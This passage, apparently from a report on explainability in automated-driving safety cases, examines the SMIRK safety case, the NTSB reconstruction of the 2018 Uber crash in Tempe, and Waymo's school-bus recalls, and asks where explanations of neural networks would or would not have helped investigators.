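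Another interviewee said that ordinary software testing relies on the assumption that a result for one input also holds for similar inputs. With a neural network, it is hard to tell which inputs are similar. An explanation could suggest how to group the test images, such as by the contrast between a pedestrian's legs and the road, even if the explanation never appears in the safety case.

### A safety case without explanations

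Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, but a Swedish group has published one for a pedestrian-braking system called SMIRK. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, developed the system and its safety case together, following AMLAS. SMIRK works only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. It decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. A radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time until a collision.
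2. If that time is less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules removes impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes.

The safety case turns the goal of braking for pedestrians into measurable requirements. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. This last requirement limits runs of misses, but the detector could still miss the same person every time if that person appeared in fewer than 1% of the sequences.

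The 34 pieces of evidence that AMLAS prescribes include requirements, datasets, the trained model, test results and a log of erroneous behaviour, but no explanation of the network's outputs. Borg and colleagues give medium priority to making the model interpretable to the safety assessor. They state that SMIRK's models "do not actively explain their outputs", but still consider the evidence sufficient for the conditions they chose.

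This conflicts with the scoring by Priyadershi and colleagues. They derived the need for a directed causal chain from four publications, including AMLAS, yet Borg and colleagues completed all six stages of AMLAS without a causal model of the network. The requirement therefore comes at least partly from a strict reading of those publications. However, no certification body approved Borg and colleagues' SMIRK safety case, and ISO/PAS 8800 did not yet exist.

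SMIRK could do without explanations mainly because it operates in such limited conditions. It drives on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues could therefore vary the pedestrian's speed, direction and distance systematically, which gave 616 scenarios for each of eight computer-generated figures. They developed the detector with three adult figures and reserved a businesswoman, a boy and a road worker for the final verification. The reserved figures are a fair test of whether the network can recognise unfamiliar people, but nobody could list all the pedestrians in a real city this way.

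The anomaly detector is meant to prevent braking for things that are not people, so it can suppress braking but not trigger it. If a real pedestrian looks too unlike the training data, SMIRK may reject the detection and fail to brake. Even in this limited setting, an explanation would be useful if it showed an engineer which part of the image caused the rejection. Borg and colleagues rated the hazard of missing a pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, a reason that would not apply to a driverless car.

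### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table shows how the software classified Herzberg and what path it predicted for her.

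| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
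| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. At 45 mph (20 m/s), with half a second to react and braking at 7 m/s², the car needed about 39 metres to stop, which it would cover in two seconds at full speed. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, which would have added about 0.7 seconds. That left roughly three seconds between the first detection and the last moment when the car could have begun to respond and still stopped in time.

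The software wasted this time because, whenever an object's label changed, it stopped using the record of where the object had been, so it could no longer calculate that Herzberg was moving across the road. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause violent braking. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. Braking at a constant 7 m/s² from the moment the software predicted the collision would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph.

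The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor management of safety risks, among other factors. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

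The investigators thus produced much of what Priyadershi and colleagues require of an incident investigation. They traced how changing labels led to late braking, and Volvo's simulation tested what would have happened with one factor changed. They could do this without a learned causal model because they had time-stamped logs and many of the decisive steps were design rules that Uber's engineers could describe. Uber fixed two of those rules without explaining the classifier. The revised software keeps an object's movement history when its label changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even if braking can only soften the impact. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

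The logs do not show why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The final report attributes this to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. Another NTSB document, quoted by NBC Boston, says the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. But the final report also says the software could predict a crossing path for someone away from a crosswalk if it had continually classified them as a pedestrian. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the explanation could be either a fixed rule that blocked the label or a classifier that failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle.

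Engineers with access to the software could settle the question by rerunning the recorded data, once with a crosswalk added to the map and once with the bicycle removed. A heat map of the camera image would be less useful, because the log attributes nearly all the labels to the lidar, and Herzberg became visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before the impact.

Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the software's weakness became fatal there.

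### Waymo and the school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed such buses. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

According to this filing, the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, and then drove on too early. Waymo's software includes a function that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. Waymo therefore places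 the fault in prediction and planning, not in recognizing the bus. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

A heat map would probably have been falsely reassuring here. It could have correctly shown that the network used the flashing lights and the stop arm, and the car would still have driven on. A test that placed every new release in front of a stopped school bus and checked whether the car waited could have revealed the fault without any explanation of the network's output.

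Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over clearing the way. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told the regulator about five more incidents in November after software updates.

The best-documented case after the update occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car then sent a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

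In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo had completed the update. NHTSA still has to determine what caused them. Apart from the remote assistant's wrong answer in January, there is therefore no public finding on whether perception, planning or remote staff were at fault after the update.

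Waymo attributed the incidents to a conflict between prediction and planning, an explanation that can be tested by whether they stopped after the repair. They continued, so either the repair was incomplete or there were other causes, such as wrong answers from remote staff.

However, the update may have reduced incidents even though most came after it. The first known incident was only eight weeks before the end of the update, while the query came about 50 weeks after. If the regulator's count covers that whole period, most incidents would fall after the update even if the weekly rate had dropped by 80%. Judging the repair would require the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator has not published even the total number of incidents, and that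 Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

The NTSB does not say why the car in the January incident asked about the signals, and an explanation of the perception network could help show why. The network may have detected the bus and missed the lights, it may have detected both with low confidence, or the software may ask this question at every stopped school bus. Each possibility would need a different repair. The network's confidence in "school bus", "flashing lights" and "stop arm" when the car asked would narrow them down. If the network had missed the lights, engineers could edit the recorded images, for example by removing the morning sun's glare, and run it again to find out why.
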